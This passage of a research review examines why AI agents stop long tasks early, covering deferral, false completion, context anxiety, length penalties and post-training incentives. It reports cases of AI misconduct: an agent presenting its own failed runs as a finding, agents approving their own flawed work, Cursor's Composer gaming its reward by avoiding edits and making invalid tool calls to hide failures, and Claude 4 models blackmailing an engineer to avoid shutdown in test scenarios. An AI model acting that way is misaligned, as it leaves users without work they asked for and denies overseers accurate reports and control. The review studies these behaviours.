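| Inability | Stalls after repeated failures | Often names an obstacle | The agent makes no useful progress |
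| Declared scope narrowing | Steady | Presents a smaller job as the result and says what it left out | The agent can usually do the rest |

Suppose an agent has to check 60 supplier invoices against the original orders and may make up to 900 tool calls. It stops after 200 calls, having checked 20 invoices correctly. At about ten calls each, the other 40 should need about 400 calls, and it has 700 left. The last few invoices took no longer than the first few, and no error kept recurring. A lack of calls or ability is therefore a poor explanation for why it stopped.

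The agent writes in its final message that it has checked 20 invoices, that the other 40 would take several days, and that they would be best done in a follow-up session. This is deferral, because the agent acknowledges the remaining work and returns it to the user undone.

If the agent had ended the same 200 calls by reporting that all 60 invoices matched, that would be false completion. If it had explained that it checked only the 20 largest because they carried most of the risk, it would have openly narrowed the scope. If it had spent its last 60 calls failing to open the 21st invoice, inability would be the better explanation, even if its message also mentioned several days.

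An analyst should also look at runs that continued, because the words "several days" don't show that a human time estimate caused the stop. If agents that finish the job mention days just as often in their plans and progress notes, the phrase doesn't predict stopping. If the phrase appears mostly in runs that stop, human time estimates become a more plausible cause, although large jobs could still lead to both the phrase and the stop.

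Liu and colleagues prompted agents in SkillHorizon to explain why if they ended a task before completing it, so the records should contain many explanations. They analyzed stopping by goals met and allowance used, but did not report how often agents gave each reason or mentioned hours, days or a later session. They also don't quote the agent's final message from the 81-page run, so we can't tell whether that run was a case of deferral, false completion or declared scope narrowing.

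### Why failure counts can miss early stopping

Studies of why agents fail at long tasks often have no category for an agent choosing to stop. For *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened tasks by inserting extra steps or joining several independent tasks. Success fell sharply beyond a certain task length, which differed between the four settings.

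A language model then sorted the failures into seven categories, and on 40 runs its labels agreed closely with a human's. Four categories cover problems that arise while the agent works: misjudging the environment, misunderstanding the instruction, planning badly and building on earlier errors. These made up 72.5% of the failures. The other 27.5% came from limited memory, forgetting instructions and false assumptions.

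None of the seven categories covers an agent that could have continued but chose to stop. If an agent did three of five joined tasks and handed back the rest, the judge had to call this a planning error or a misunderstood instruction, so we can't tell from the results how common deferral was. The results do show that agents fail at long tasks for many reasons unrelated to how much work they think is enough.

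*SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes "Stopping Too Early" among 36 kinds of failure gathered from earlier research, but the list does not show how often each one occurs.

The joined tasks could still help test for a limit on one sitting. An agent with such a limit should do the first few tasks about as well as usual and leave the later ones untouched, whereas an agent that makes random mistakes should attempt the later ones too. The overall success rate can't distinguish these patterns, because both kinds of run count as failures.

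### Settling for a first attempt

An agent can also do too little without leaving an obvious gap. The research group Epoch AI gives agents tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and grades the results by the standards it applies to its staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

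In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A careful researcher would have raised the token limit and run the experiment again. The agent seems to have misunderstood its result, so this case is closer to false completion than to deferral.

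*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round with six models, including these two newer ones. None met the standard for employees. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts. This could reflect a learned sense of how much work is enough, but a model that can't detect the flaws in its first attempt would do the same. A score for the finished work can't distinguish these explanations. Asking the agent to list the weaknesses of its first attempt before it stops would help. If it can name serious ones and still submits the work, failure to detect flaws is a less likely explanation.

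Heavy spending with little progress is clearer evidence of inability. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, but their best efforts achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement.

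### Agents that do not stop

Some agents have the opposite problem and can continue indefinitely. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that lack an effective limit. Their tool reported 74, and they confirmed 68 of these by hand, in 47 projects.

One of these loops is in Bisheng, a platform for building applications with language models. Its code calls a model, adds the web search the model requests to the conversation, and calls the model again. This repeats for as long as the model keeps requesting searches, and that part of the code doesn't limit the number of rounds. Hou and colleagues analysed code, not runs, so they show that such loops are possible but not how often models get stuck in them.

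Wang and colleagues describe an incident from another study in which two email agents relayed messages to each other indefinitely, because neither had a check for when to stop. If agents limited their work in every setting, this exchange should eventually have ended.

The same model could still both give up on a large job and get stuck in an endless exchange. The DocOps instructions list all 81 pages the agent has to publish, so it can judge the size of the job before it begins. In an endless exchange, each message looks like a small new request, and the agent may never consider how much it has already done. A limit based on how big a job looks in advance would therefore stop the agent on the DocOps job but not in the endless exchange.

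## Reports from developers and users of deployed agents

Companies that build products on language models see agents do real work for customers, in far more runs than any benchmark contains. But they rarely publish counts, and they often change the model, the instructions and the harness together, so their reports can show that a behaviour exists but are much weaker evidence of how common it is or what causes it. The most informative case is "context anxiety", because one company changed a single setting and the agent stopped cutting its work short.

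### Context anxiety

In September 2025, Cognition rebuilt its coding agent Devin around Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reports that the company's researchers saw the model summarise its work and make quicker decisions in order to finish as it neared the end of its context window. They also found that it consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, giving very precise but wrong figures. As a result, it sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished even when it had plenty of room.

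Cognition restored the agent's normal behaviour by switching on a trial mode with a window of one million tokens but letting the agent use only 200,000. According to Anthropic, that is Sonnet 4.5's standard window, so the agent appeared to have more room but could use no more than before.

Suppose an agent has used 150,000 tokens of a 200,000-token window and needs 30,000 more to finish. It has 50,000 left but estimates that it has only 10,000, a fifth of the true figure, so it wraps up early. In a one-million-token window, it would have 850,000 left after the same work, and the same error would give an estimate of 170,000. The agent would then finish the task at 180,000 tokens, still under the cap.

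This suggests that at least one deployed model weighed its remaining work against a budget. The argument that inflated effort estimates lead to early stopping assumes that models do this. But the model misjudged its token budget, and Cognition did not change the model's estimate of the effort. The evidence is also informal. Cognition had been testing the model for only a few days when it announced the new Devin, and the million-token mode may have differed from the standard one in other ways.

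Anthropic met the same problem in a harness for long programming jobs. The harness could free up room in the context window by compaction or by a reset. Compaction replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, and the same agent carries on. A reset clears the window and starts a new agent, which reads a handover note about the state of the work and the next steps. Anthropic found that compaction alone was not enough for Sonnet 4.5 to do well on long tasks, so its engineers used resets, which took extra tokens and time.

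Compaction frees up room, so it is odd that it wasn't enough. Anthropic's explanation is that compaction doesn't give the agent a clean slate. The agent may have kept misjudging how much room it had. Or it may have seen from the summary how much it had already done, and stopped because that seemed like enough work for one session. The second possibility would support an effort norm, but Devin also had a long history when it stopped early, and in that case a larger window solved the problem.

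The behaviour had largely disappeared in the next model, Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's engineers dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* makes the stronger claim that the behaviour was "gone", and calls the resets "dead weight". "Largely" seems safer than "gone", because neither account includes a count and one user who gave Opus 4.5 big tasks saw many cases in which it stopped just before its context ran out. That user saw this much less with Opus 4.6 and a window of one million tokens.

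Opus 4.5 may also have had less information about its limit. Some Claude models can track how much of their context window remains, a feature Anthropic calls context awareness. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* names four models with it, including Sonnet 4.5 but no Opus models. If Opus 4.5 lacked this feature, it may have kept working because it had no running count to react to.

### A limit that programmers do not have

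Human programmers have no context window, so a model can't have learned this limit from records of how long they work. A sense of how much a programmer can do in a day also wouldn't explain why a larger window solved the problem.

Human norms could still have contributed. An agent has to estimate how much work is left to decide whether it fits in the remaining tokens, and it may base that estimate on human experience. This is somewhat unlikely to be the main cause, because agents in the forecasting experiments tended to underestimate how many tokens jobs would need, which should make them run out of tokens rather than stop early.

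The agent also seems to react to the limit as people react to an approaching deadline, when they hurry, settle for quick decisions and leave notes for whoever takes over. A model could learn that reaction from human writing and apply it to a limit that only machines have. Cognition capped every run at 200,000 tokens, so we cannot tell from its remedy whether Sonnet 4.5 would have stopped for some other reason in a much longer session.

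### Instructions against stopping early

In October 2025, Anthropic warned developers that Sonnet 4.5 might try to wrap up as it approached its context limit, so it evidently thought the problem common enough to write about. It suggested adding a paragraph to the agent's instructions to explain that the harness will compact the context automatically and to tell the agent to "never artificially stop any task early". More than a year later, Anthropic still recommends almost identical wording.

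Two later guides, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, describe other ways in which agents stop:

| Model | Behaviour | Advice to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Wraps up work near the context limit | Explain that the session can continue after compaction |
| Fable 5 | In very long sessions, occasionally suggests a new session, offers to hand over or trims its own work | Hide any countdown of remaining tokens, or tell the agent it has ample room |
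| Fable 5 | Deep into a session, occasionally announces a step without taking it, or asks for permission it doesn't need | Say that the user is not watching and cannot answer |
| Fable 5.1 | On complex work, sometimes announces the next step and stops, or asks to do something already requested | Say that the user is not watching, and that the whole request is the job |

Offering to continue in a new session is as close as anything in these guides to a human sense of "enough for today." But Anthropic reports that the most common trigger is a visible token countdown, which again suggests that the context limit is the cause. The model has a window of one million tokens, five times the size of Sonnet 4.5's, so a larger window has not entirely eliminated the behavior.

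Anthropic's advice for Fable 5.1 comes close to testing whether the agent stops out of deference. Anthropic recommends a long block of instructions that tells the agent in advance it need not ask, and says much of the effect comes from the opening sentence, which tells the model that the user isn't watching in real time. That sentence doesn't mention the size of the job, the length of the session or how fast the agent works. If it prevents many of the stops, those stops probably had more to do with expecting a reply than with a limit on one sitting. However, Anthropic gives no figures, and the rest of the block also tells the agent not to stop "because the context or session is long".

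A second set of instructions for Fable 5.1 tells it not to "quietly narrow, widen, or swap" what the user asked for. Fable 5.1 also tends to do too much. On open-ended features, it may fix nearby code, add behaviour nobody requested or write more tests than the change needs. Anthropic found that an instruction against extras reduced them substantially, with no measurable change in how often the agent succeeded. A general preference for less work would not produce these extras, though the same model could still avoid jobs that look very large.

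Advice for newer models still covers early stopping. In its overview of how these models differ from earlier ones, Anthropic lists "finishing long tasks" for Fable 5.2 and "early stopping in long agent prompts" for Haiku 5.5. By contrast, Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes how Cognition trusts Fable 5 to work through the night. This is a customer story on the vendor's own website, so it is evidence of what the agent can do when things go well, not of what it usually does.

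A published version of Claude Code's prompt told the model to plan without timelines, giving "2-3 weeks" as an example of what to avoid, and discouraged it from suggesting that work could wait until later. Anthropic evidently saw such phrases often enough to forbid them. But the rule governs only what the agent writes, so an agent could obey it and still stop working at the same point. Anthropic also retunes Claude Code before each new model, so the rule may not apply to current versions. These revisions make anecdotes from different months hard to compare, since a user may see fewer estimates because the prompt changed, not because the model is better informed.

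OpenAI's advice for GPT-5.5 is more neutral. OpenAI recommends that developers define success criteria and stopping rules, especially for long-running work, and its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* has a section on stopping conditions. Stopping rules can keep an agent from working too long as well as from giving up too soon, so recommending them is not an admission that GPT-5.5 stops early.

### Stops and phases that come from the software

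Some of the boundaries in an agent's work come from the people who built its harness. Anthropic told the agent in its application-building harness to work in "sprints", taking one feature at a time from a specification. Before each sprint, the agent and a second copy of Claude agreed on what "done" would mean. The name and routine resemble those of human software teams, but engineers imposed them because earlier models went off track on long jobs. They removed the sprints when Opus 4.6 arrived. A user who saw only the finished plan, with its ten sprints, might easily have thought the model divided the work that way because of what it had learned about human working time.

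In the same project, an agent appeared to do too little. Anthropic asked for a program for making retro video games, with editors for levels and characters and a mode for playing the result. A separate planning agent expanded the one-sentence request into 16 features. Without a planner, the agent started building at once and produced a less complete application. The planner had instructions to be ambitious and went well beyond the request, so the less complete result is not scope narrowing in the strict sense.

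The single agent's actual failure was that it delivered a program in which the characters appeared on screen but did not respond to the controls, so the play mode the user had requested didn't work. Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work, even when it is plainly mediocre. A copy of Claude that checked another's work was not much better at first. It found real faults, persuaded itself that they didn't matter, and approved the result. An agent that judges work this leniently will often stop early even if it has no belief about how long the rest would take.

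Users can also mistake a software fault for a decision by the agent. In *Agent interrupted mid-task*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that its agent had begun stopping mid-task, for instance after adding a heading but before writing the text under it. The problem had started that day and occurred with different models within a couple of hours. Several models are unlikely to have acquired the same habit on one day, so a fault in the product or its connection to the models is a better explanation.

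*Agent ends turn after updateTodos only* is harder to interpret. GPT-5.5, also in Cursor, said it would save its changes to a file, updated its to-do list and ended its turn after a little over a minute without editing anything. The same thing happened in a fresh conversation, after the user had told the agent to make all the edits in that turn. A full context window is therefore unlikely to be the cause, and the agent should have had no need to ask permission. The cause could still be a fault in how Cursor passes on the model's requests to edit files. Since the agent had just said it would make the edit, it doesn't seem to have been putting the work off until another day.

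### Estimates that are 40 times too high

Complaints about time estimates come mostly from individual developers. Other developers have since quoted the factor of about 40 from Stark's ten-minute phase. Another developer, Eivind Kjosbakken, reported that Claude estimated three to four weeks for a chatbot feature that took one day. At five working days a week, the estimate was 15 to 20 times the actual time, and that day may have included time he spent giving instructions and checking the result.

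In the main forecasting study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, agents overestimated by average factors of only 1.3 to about 3. Developers and users may report larger errors because people tend to write about the most absurd cases. If the study's errors followed a bell curve on a log scale, with the reported average bias and deviation, then by a rough calculation about one in 65 of GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts and about one in 600 of Fable 5.1's would be at least 40 times too high. Developers give agents so many jobs that even the lower rate would produce plenty of cases to write about.

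Selection can't fully explain such estimates, because Stark saw them repeatedly over several months. He had also asked for a plan, which invites a longer answer than a question about the agent's own running time.

These stories are also poor evidence about whether high estimates stop work from being done, because a developer discovers that an estimate was 40 times too high only when the agent goes on to do the work. If an agent says that a feature needs three weeks and the developer believes it and drops the idea, nobody learns how long the agent would have taken. The published cases therefore come mostly from runs in which the estimate did not prevent the work. The cases in which it did matter most here, but they tend to go unnoticed.

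### Pauses and copied estimates in the AI Village

The AI Village is a project in which agents based on leading models have worked together on computers since April 2025. Its records are useful because the agents were working on tasks rather than answering a researcher's questions about time. In a preliminary analysis, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that the agents tracked their working time accurately when timestamps were available. Across 6,070 recorded pauses, in which an agent chose to stay idle, the typical gap between estimated and real time more than doubled.

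An agent may find the length of a pause harder to judge than the length of a work session because it sees almost nothing happen during a pause. While working, it sees programs finish and files change, often with timestamps. In any case, an agent's mistakes about how long it waited are not evidence that it overestimates the effort a job needs.

The agents also copied one another's estimates. After seeing another agent's estimate, an agent typically made a next guess within two minutes of it, compared with 19 minutes in matched cases. One agent said it had worked for "80+ minutes" when it had worked for 74. A second agent confirmed the claim within 25 seconds, and a third then repeated it.

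An agent that says a task will take "two weeks" may be repeating a figure from a plan, ticket or comment it read earlier in the session, rather than relying on its training. This could happen in a project that people started, since its files may contain human estimates. To check, an analyst would have to search everything the agent read before it gave the estimate, and developers who post anecdotes rarely include that material.

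### The winter break theory

In late 2023, many users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, giving them an outline instead of finished code or telling them to fill in the rest themselves. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints and said that it had not updated the model since 11 November. Some users then suggested that the model was doing less because it had learned from human writing that people do less in December. This was possible in principle, since ChatGPT's hidden instructions included the date.

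Rob Lynch, a developer, tested whether GPT-4 Turbo writes shorter answers when it is given a December date. He sent it the same programming request 477 times with a date in May and 477 times with a date in December. The answers averaged 4,298 characters with the May date and 4,086 with the December date, a difference of about 5% that was very unlikely to be due to chance. Ian Arawjo, a researcher, tried to repeat the result with fewer answers and found no significant difference. A small sample can easily miss an effect of 5%, so his attempt doesn't refute Lynch's.

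Even if the difference was real, it did little to support the theory. Lynch used one request and compared only May and December, so he could not show that December was special. Answers dated March or August might have differed from May's by just as much. He also measured length in characters, and a program 5% shorter may still do everything the user asked. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a remark about being in a hurry shortened models' answers by at least as much without making them less accurate.

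The theory was popular because it was easy to believe that models, which learn from people, had learned to slow down in December as people do. The idea that agents stop early because they have learned human working hours is similarly easy to believe. Lynch at least varied the supposed cause, but nobody appears to have done the same for agents' estimates of effort.

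## Which parts of training could produce the behaviour

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a collection of mostly human text. In post-training, developers refine it with example conversations and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward strengthens what it did in its better attempts. A human effort norm would have to enter during pretraining, persist through post-training and affect when the agent stops. But post-training could also teach an agent to stop early, independently of any human norm.

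### How a predicted sentence can end a session

Programmers often finish one part of a job and write that they will leave the rest for a follow-up. A model that predicts what a competent programmer would write next will sometimes predict a statement like that, especially after a neatly finished first part.

In some harnesses, an agent can end the session just by writing a message. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe Leaf, a harness they built for a small coding model. Leaf continues the run if the model's response includes a tool call and otherwise treats the response as the final answer. An agent that pauses to write an update, as a colleague would, without a tool call therefore ends its run, even if it never compared the remaining work with a budget.

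This route needs fewer assumptions than the argument about inflated estimates, and it fits reports of agents that announce their next step and then end their turn without taking it. But stopping would then depend on the harness as well as the norm. Kim and colleagues first tried a harness with a separate command for finishing. About 96% of runs by their starting model, Qwen3.5-4B, hit the turn limit there, often without submitting. The same model solved 8.3% of the problems in one version of SWE-bench in that harness and 37.2% in a second harness, Leaf. The two harnesses also had different tools, so the ending rule may explain only part of the gain. A larger model, MiniMax-M2.5, scored 66.5% in both.

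### The view that post-training selects a character

*The persona selection model*, published by Anthropic researchers in February 2026, gives a broader account. On this view, a model learns in pretraining to imitate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then works like evidence about which persona the assistant is. Each training example makes the personas that would have given that response more likely and the others less likely. One could then predict what an AI assistant will do by asking what its persona would do.

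Some of the evidence comes from narrow training that had broad effects. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it sometimes answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, saying for instance that the United States had 38 states. A person who uses those bird names is also more likely to believe there are 38 states. Models also describe themselves as human when nothing in post-training seems to encourage it. One Claude model running a small vending business promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. Anthropic writes in *Persona selection model*, a shorter version of the account, that it would not know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

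None of this evidence concerns how long agents work. But if the account is right, training a model to write like a conscientious engineer could also teach it to pace a job like one.

The account doesn't determine which character an agent takes its pace from. Models also draw on fictional computers, which work fast and don't get tired. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a few words about a secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. An agent that took its pace from such a character would have no reason to stop at the end of a working day.

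The account is also hard to test because it is so flexible. Its proponents count human-like behaviour as support, and attribute strange mistakes, such as the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, to a model's limited ability to play its character. Unless someone specifies the character in advance, the account could explain both an agent that stops after a day's worth of work and one that works through the night.

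Proponents of the character explanation don't claim that it accounts for everything a model does. They say post-training might also create simple mechanisms outside any character. They give the example of a model trained to hold users' attention, which could learn to switch characters whenever the user seemed bored, even if no single character had that aim. A similar mechanism could end runs that had become expensive. The proponents expect that far more post-training would leave more room for such mechanisms.

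The account also implies that training could weaken a human norm. Each long job that an agent completes in training is evidence against a character who stops at the end of the day, so the norm should be weakest on the kinds of work that developers train most and strongest on jobs unlike any in training.

### Evidence from *Teaching Claude Why*

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in ethical behaviour. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The researchers considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, nearly all of which then consisted of chats without tools. In a test with tools, the model apparently fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories.

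To change what the model fell back on, the researchers trained it on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well. In one experiment this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

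Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved properly in situations like the tests reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also reasoned about its values in the transcripts, misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

Text about AIs can therefore change what an agent does, and the effect can persist after reinforcement learning. This makes it more plausible that text about human working habits could affect agents too. But Kutasov and colleagues measured ethical conduct, not how hard agents work or when they stop. Developers also train agents heavily on programming, so their training may have no comparable gap, except perhaps for jobs much longer than those they trained on.

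The researchers also don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a badly designed reward. If agents stop early because of such a reward, stories about diligent AIs might not help.

### A reward that taught a model to defer

The company behind the code editor Cursor has described a case in which reinforcement learning did produce deferral. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how the company retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because code it hadn't written couldn't lower its reward. It edited code less and less often until the company noticed and changed the reward.

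This behaviour requires no belief about how long work takes, though a user might have taken it for deference or a sense that enough had been done for now. On this explanation, the agent should put off edits that are likely to go wrong, whereas a human effort norm would lead it to put off edits that would take a person a long time. The case concerns individual edits, so it doesn't show that agents learn to stop partway through long jobs for the same reason.

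Human preferences could have a similar effect. Small changes are easier to review, so people who grade an agent's code may prefer them. Jackson and colleagues compared versions of Composer partly by whether its edits stayed in the user's code, whether users sent a dissatisfied follow-up, and how quickly it responded. Small, safe edits would tend to do well on all three. This explanation is a conjecture, and the same measures would count against an agent that annoyed users by leaving most of the job undone.

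### Penalties on length

Long runs are expensive, so developers often penalise length during training. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a study of agents that judge code, a penalty that was always on reduced the median number of turns from 10 to 7. The agent's "hack success" rate also fell, from 62.3% to 59.1%. In *SAAS* (2026), a fixed penalty on searches could make a question-answering agent skip searches it needed, and the agent was less accurate than one rewarded only for its answers.

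A penalty is especially likely to teach an agent to give up if it also applies to failed runs. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times, and the trainer compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Some versions then divide the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. This invented example has eight attempts at each of two tasks:

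| Attempts | Rewards | Difference from average | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four succeed and four fail, with no length penalty | 1 and 0 | +0.5 and −0.5 | +1 and −1 |
| All eight fail, four quickly and four slowly, with a length penalty | −0.01 and −0.03 | +0.01 and −0.01 | +1 and −1 |

The training signal favours failing quickly on the second task as strongly as it favours success on the first. An agent trained on many tasks like the second could learn to quit near the start of any job it was likely to fail. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped in much this way on the longest tasks in SkillHorizon, but the resemblance is not evidence about how Google trained it.

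Several published designs avoid or counteract this incentive. Kim and colleagues penalise length only in successful runs, and give half the reward to runs that solve the task but hit the length limit. The main method in *Beyond the Verdict* penalises a long run only if it earns at least 90% of the full reward and at least a quarter of the runs in its group tie for the top score. *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* (2026) describes a penalty for failing a task with turns left, which discourages giving up.

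Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the fullest account of a length penalty in a commercial coding agent. The company does not divide by the standard deviation, because doing so magnifies small differences between equally correct attempts. Its penalty is

*C*(*x*) = ((1 + *kx*)^(1−*q*) − 1) / (*k*(1 − *q*))

where *x* combines the numbers of tokens, tool calls and turns, and *k* and *q* control the shape of the curve. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, values chosen here for illustration, going from 3 units of effort to 4 costs about 0.47, while going from 99 to 100 costs only 0.10. Extra effort is therefore cheaper in a run that is already long. The total still rises, so a very long job must earn enough reward to be worth finishing.

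Cursor also penalises Composer for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. That should discourage deferral, though a model could avoid the penalty by writing a shorter list. The company found that its length penalties taught the model to work more efficiently, for instance by making several tool calls at once, but it reports no measurement of whether they made the model stop too soon.

### Limits during training

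Developers may also cut long attempts short. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes interrupting a model's reasoning after 10,000 to 12,000 tokens by inserting a passage that begins "Okay, time is up", after which the model has to answer. This puts the language of a human deadline into post-training, even though the limit is in tokens. The method applies to reasoning before a single answer, and there is no evidence that it affects how agents divide long jobs.

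Whether a limit in training teaches a model to finish sooner depends partly on what the trainer does with attempts that exceed it. Counting them as failures encourages the model to finish in time, but some trainers discard them. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that many overlong runs come from agents stuck in loops, and that an agent never learns to avoid looping, and may loop more often, if the trainer discards those runs. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), models whose overlong answers the researchers discarded tended to write longer answers when the limit was 20,000 tokens.

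Discarding failures from the training data can also give a model a way to avoid having its failures counted. Cursor once left invalid tool calls out of the training data for its Composer model, and Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail.

Training in which an agent sees its remaining context could also explain some early stopping. An agent that loses reward whenever its context window fills up would learn to finish before then, and would stop too soon if it underestimated the room it had left. That would fit Claude Sonnet 4.5's context anxiety, but it is only a guess about how the model acquired the habit.

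Composer 2's training has the opposite incentive, because work done after the context window fills up still counts towards the reward. When the window fills, the model summarises its work and continues, and the final reward applies to every part of the chain, including the summaries.

### Training that makes runs longer

Post-training can also greatly extend how long an agent works. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) took an open model that already had some agent training and trained it on thousands of recorded runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced research papers. The recordings were too long for the context window, so the researchers cut them into overlapping pieces and put the task and the paper to be reproduced at the start of each piece.

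Before this training, the model's attempts to reproduce papers lasted an average of 1.52 hours and 115 turns. Afterwards they lasted 8.88 hours and 733 turns, and the average score rose from 38.6 to 55.9. Reinforcement learning with time limits of two, four and finally six hours then raised the score to 62.6.

Both versions came from the same pretrained model, so they absorbed the same human norms about work in pretraining. The nearly sixfold increase in working time must therefore come from later training. But this does not explain why the first version's runs were short. It may have stopped because it could make no more progress, rather than because it had done enough.

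The setup also encouraged long runs. The published instructions told the agent to keep working until the time limit expired, and the harness blocked the command for ending the task early in the run. The results are therefore better evidence of what training can achieve than of how the agent would respond to an ordinary request. The examples came from Sonnet 4.5, which is known for wrapping up early, but in the right setup it evidently produced runs long enough to train another model to keep working.

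Another result suggests that reinforcement learning does not generally teach agents to hurry. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares models before and after such training while varying the maximum number of turns. The trained models' advantage grew as the limit rose, and under tight limits the original models did better on some tasks. The researchers suspect that the training mainly strengthens abilities that need many turns to be useful.

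Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that some agents may follow a requested duration closely because they learned to control their run time from reinforcement learning tasks that emphasise following such requests. They did not train any models to test this. They also suggest that agents' time estimates could come from timestamps on tool calls in the training data or from assumptions about how fast the model generates text, but say that their experiments do not distinguish between these two sources.

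### What differences between models imply

Large differences between leading models point towards post-training as the source of the behaviour. GPT-6 Astra follows requested durations far more closely than Fable 5.1, and Opus 5 rebuilt programs for about three times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol. These models presumably learned from much of the same public writing, so a norm from that writing should affect them all similarly.

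The inference is not certain, because companies don't publish all their training data and the models may differ in size and design. Different training text can also produce different behaviour when post-training is the same. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained models on different documents about the values they were meant to have, then gave them identical fine-tuning, and found that they could adopt different values. The comparison in *KLong* avoids this problem because it kept the pretrained model the same.

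Even if post-training explains the differences, the models could have started with the same human norm, which each company's training then weakened by a different amount. Fable 5.1, Astra and Sol had different run times but the same median forecast, 15 minutes, which is a slight hint of something shared. If this holds more widely, agents may get their expectations about time from text they have in common, and their stopping points from training that differs between models. Those expectations would then have little influence on when agents stop.

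This is weak evidence, since it comes from three agents, and they could all have chosen a round number like 15 minutes for unrelated reasons.

### What models know about themselves

An agent that understands itself accurately might avoid some early stops, whichever part of training causes them. Laine, Chughtai and colleagues (2024) tested models' self-knowledge with the *Situational Awareness Dataset*, more than 13,000 questions about what a model is, what it can do and what situation it is in. All 16 models did better than chance, but on some tasks even the best scored far below the human baseline.

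Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model did, even when the second had trained on examples of the first model's behaviour. This suggests that the first model had some access to facts about itself that were not in the examples. The method worked on simple tasks but failed on more complex ones.

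A model could not work out how many minutes a job will take by introspection alone, however good, because the time depends partly on things outside the model, such as the speed of the computers that run it and of the programs it calls. Pretraining can't teach it this either, because pretraining ends before anyone has used the finished model, so the text can describe only older systems.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that agents judge elapsed time mainly from records. They asked agents how long their finished runs had taken. When Sol had the session's usual record, its answers were typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other clues about time, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's to about 2.6. Sol's and Astra's errors came mostly from short science questions, and all three agents did better on the longer tasks.

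A model may also fail to apply what it has learned about itself. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and found that the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model could similarly learn that Claude finishes a certain kind of job in minutes and still write "two weeks" when it plans that job itself.

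## Giving agents an accurate picture of their own speed

A model can't learn from training how fast it will run once people use it, but developers can supply that information later. Putting the time in the text the agent reads takes the fewest resources, and retraining the model takes the most. Researchers have tried both, along with some methods in between. They measured whether agents judged time better or made better use of a budget, but not whether agents handed back less work.

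### Time cues in the record

An agent needs very little help to work out how long it has already taken. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took finished runs of 23 tasks and asked the agents how long each run had lasted. Ten of the tasks were science questions, ten involved reproducing published research, and three were jobs on a command line. The researchers asked under five conditions, removing information step by step:

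| Condition | What the agent had when it answered |
|---|---|
| Clock | The finished session, its usual tools and a tool that reports elapsed time |
| Usual tools | The finished session and its usual tools |
| No tools | The finished session only |
| Replay | A transcript rebuilt from the session's log |
| Scrubbed | The rebuilt transcript without timestamps, other time cues or the model's encrypted reasoning |

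With the clock, the answers were almost exact. Errors were similar across the next three conditions and rose sharply only in the last, where GPT-5.6 Sol's typical error grew about fivefold.

Agents can judge time without a clock because their ordinary work produces time cues, such as the dates in file listings and the run times reported by testing programs. Every transcript the researchers examined contained such cues, and many agents searched their own transcripts for them.

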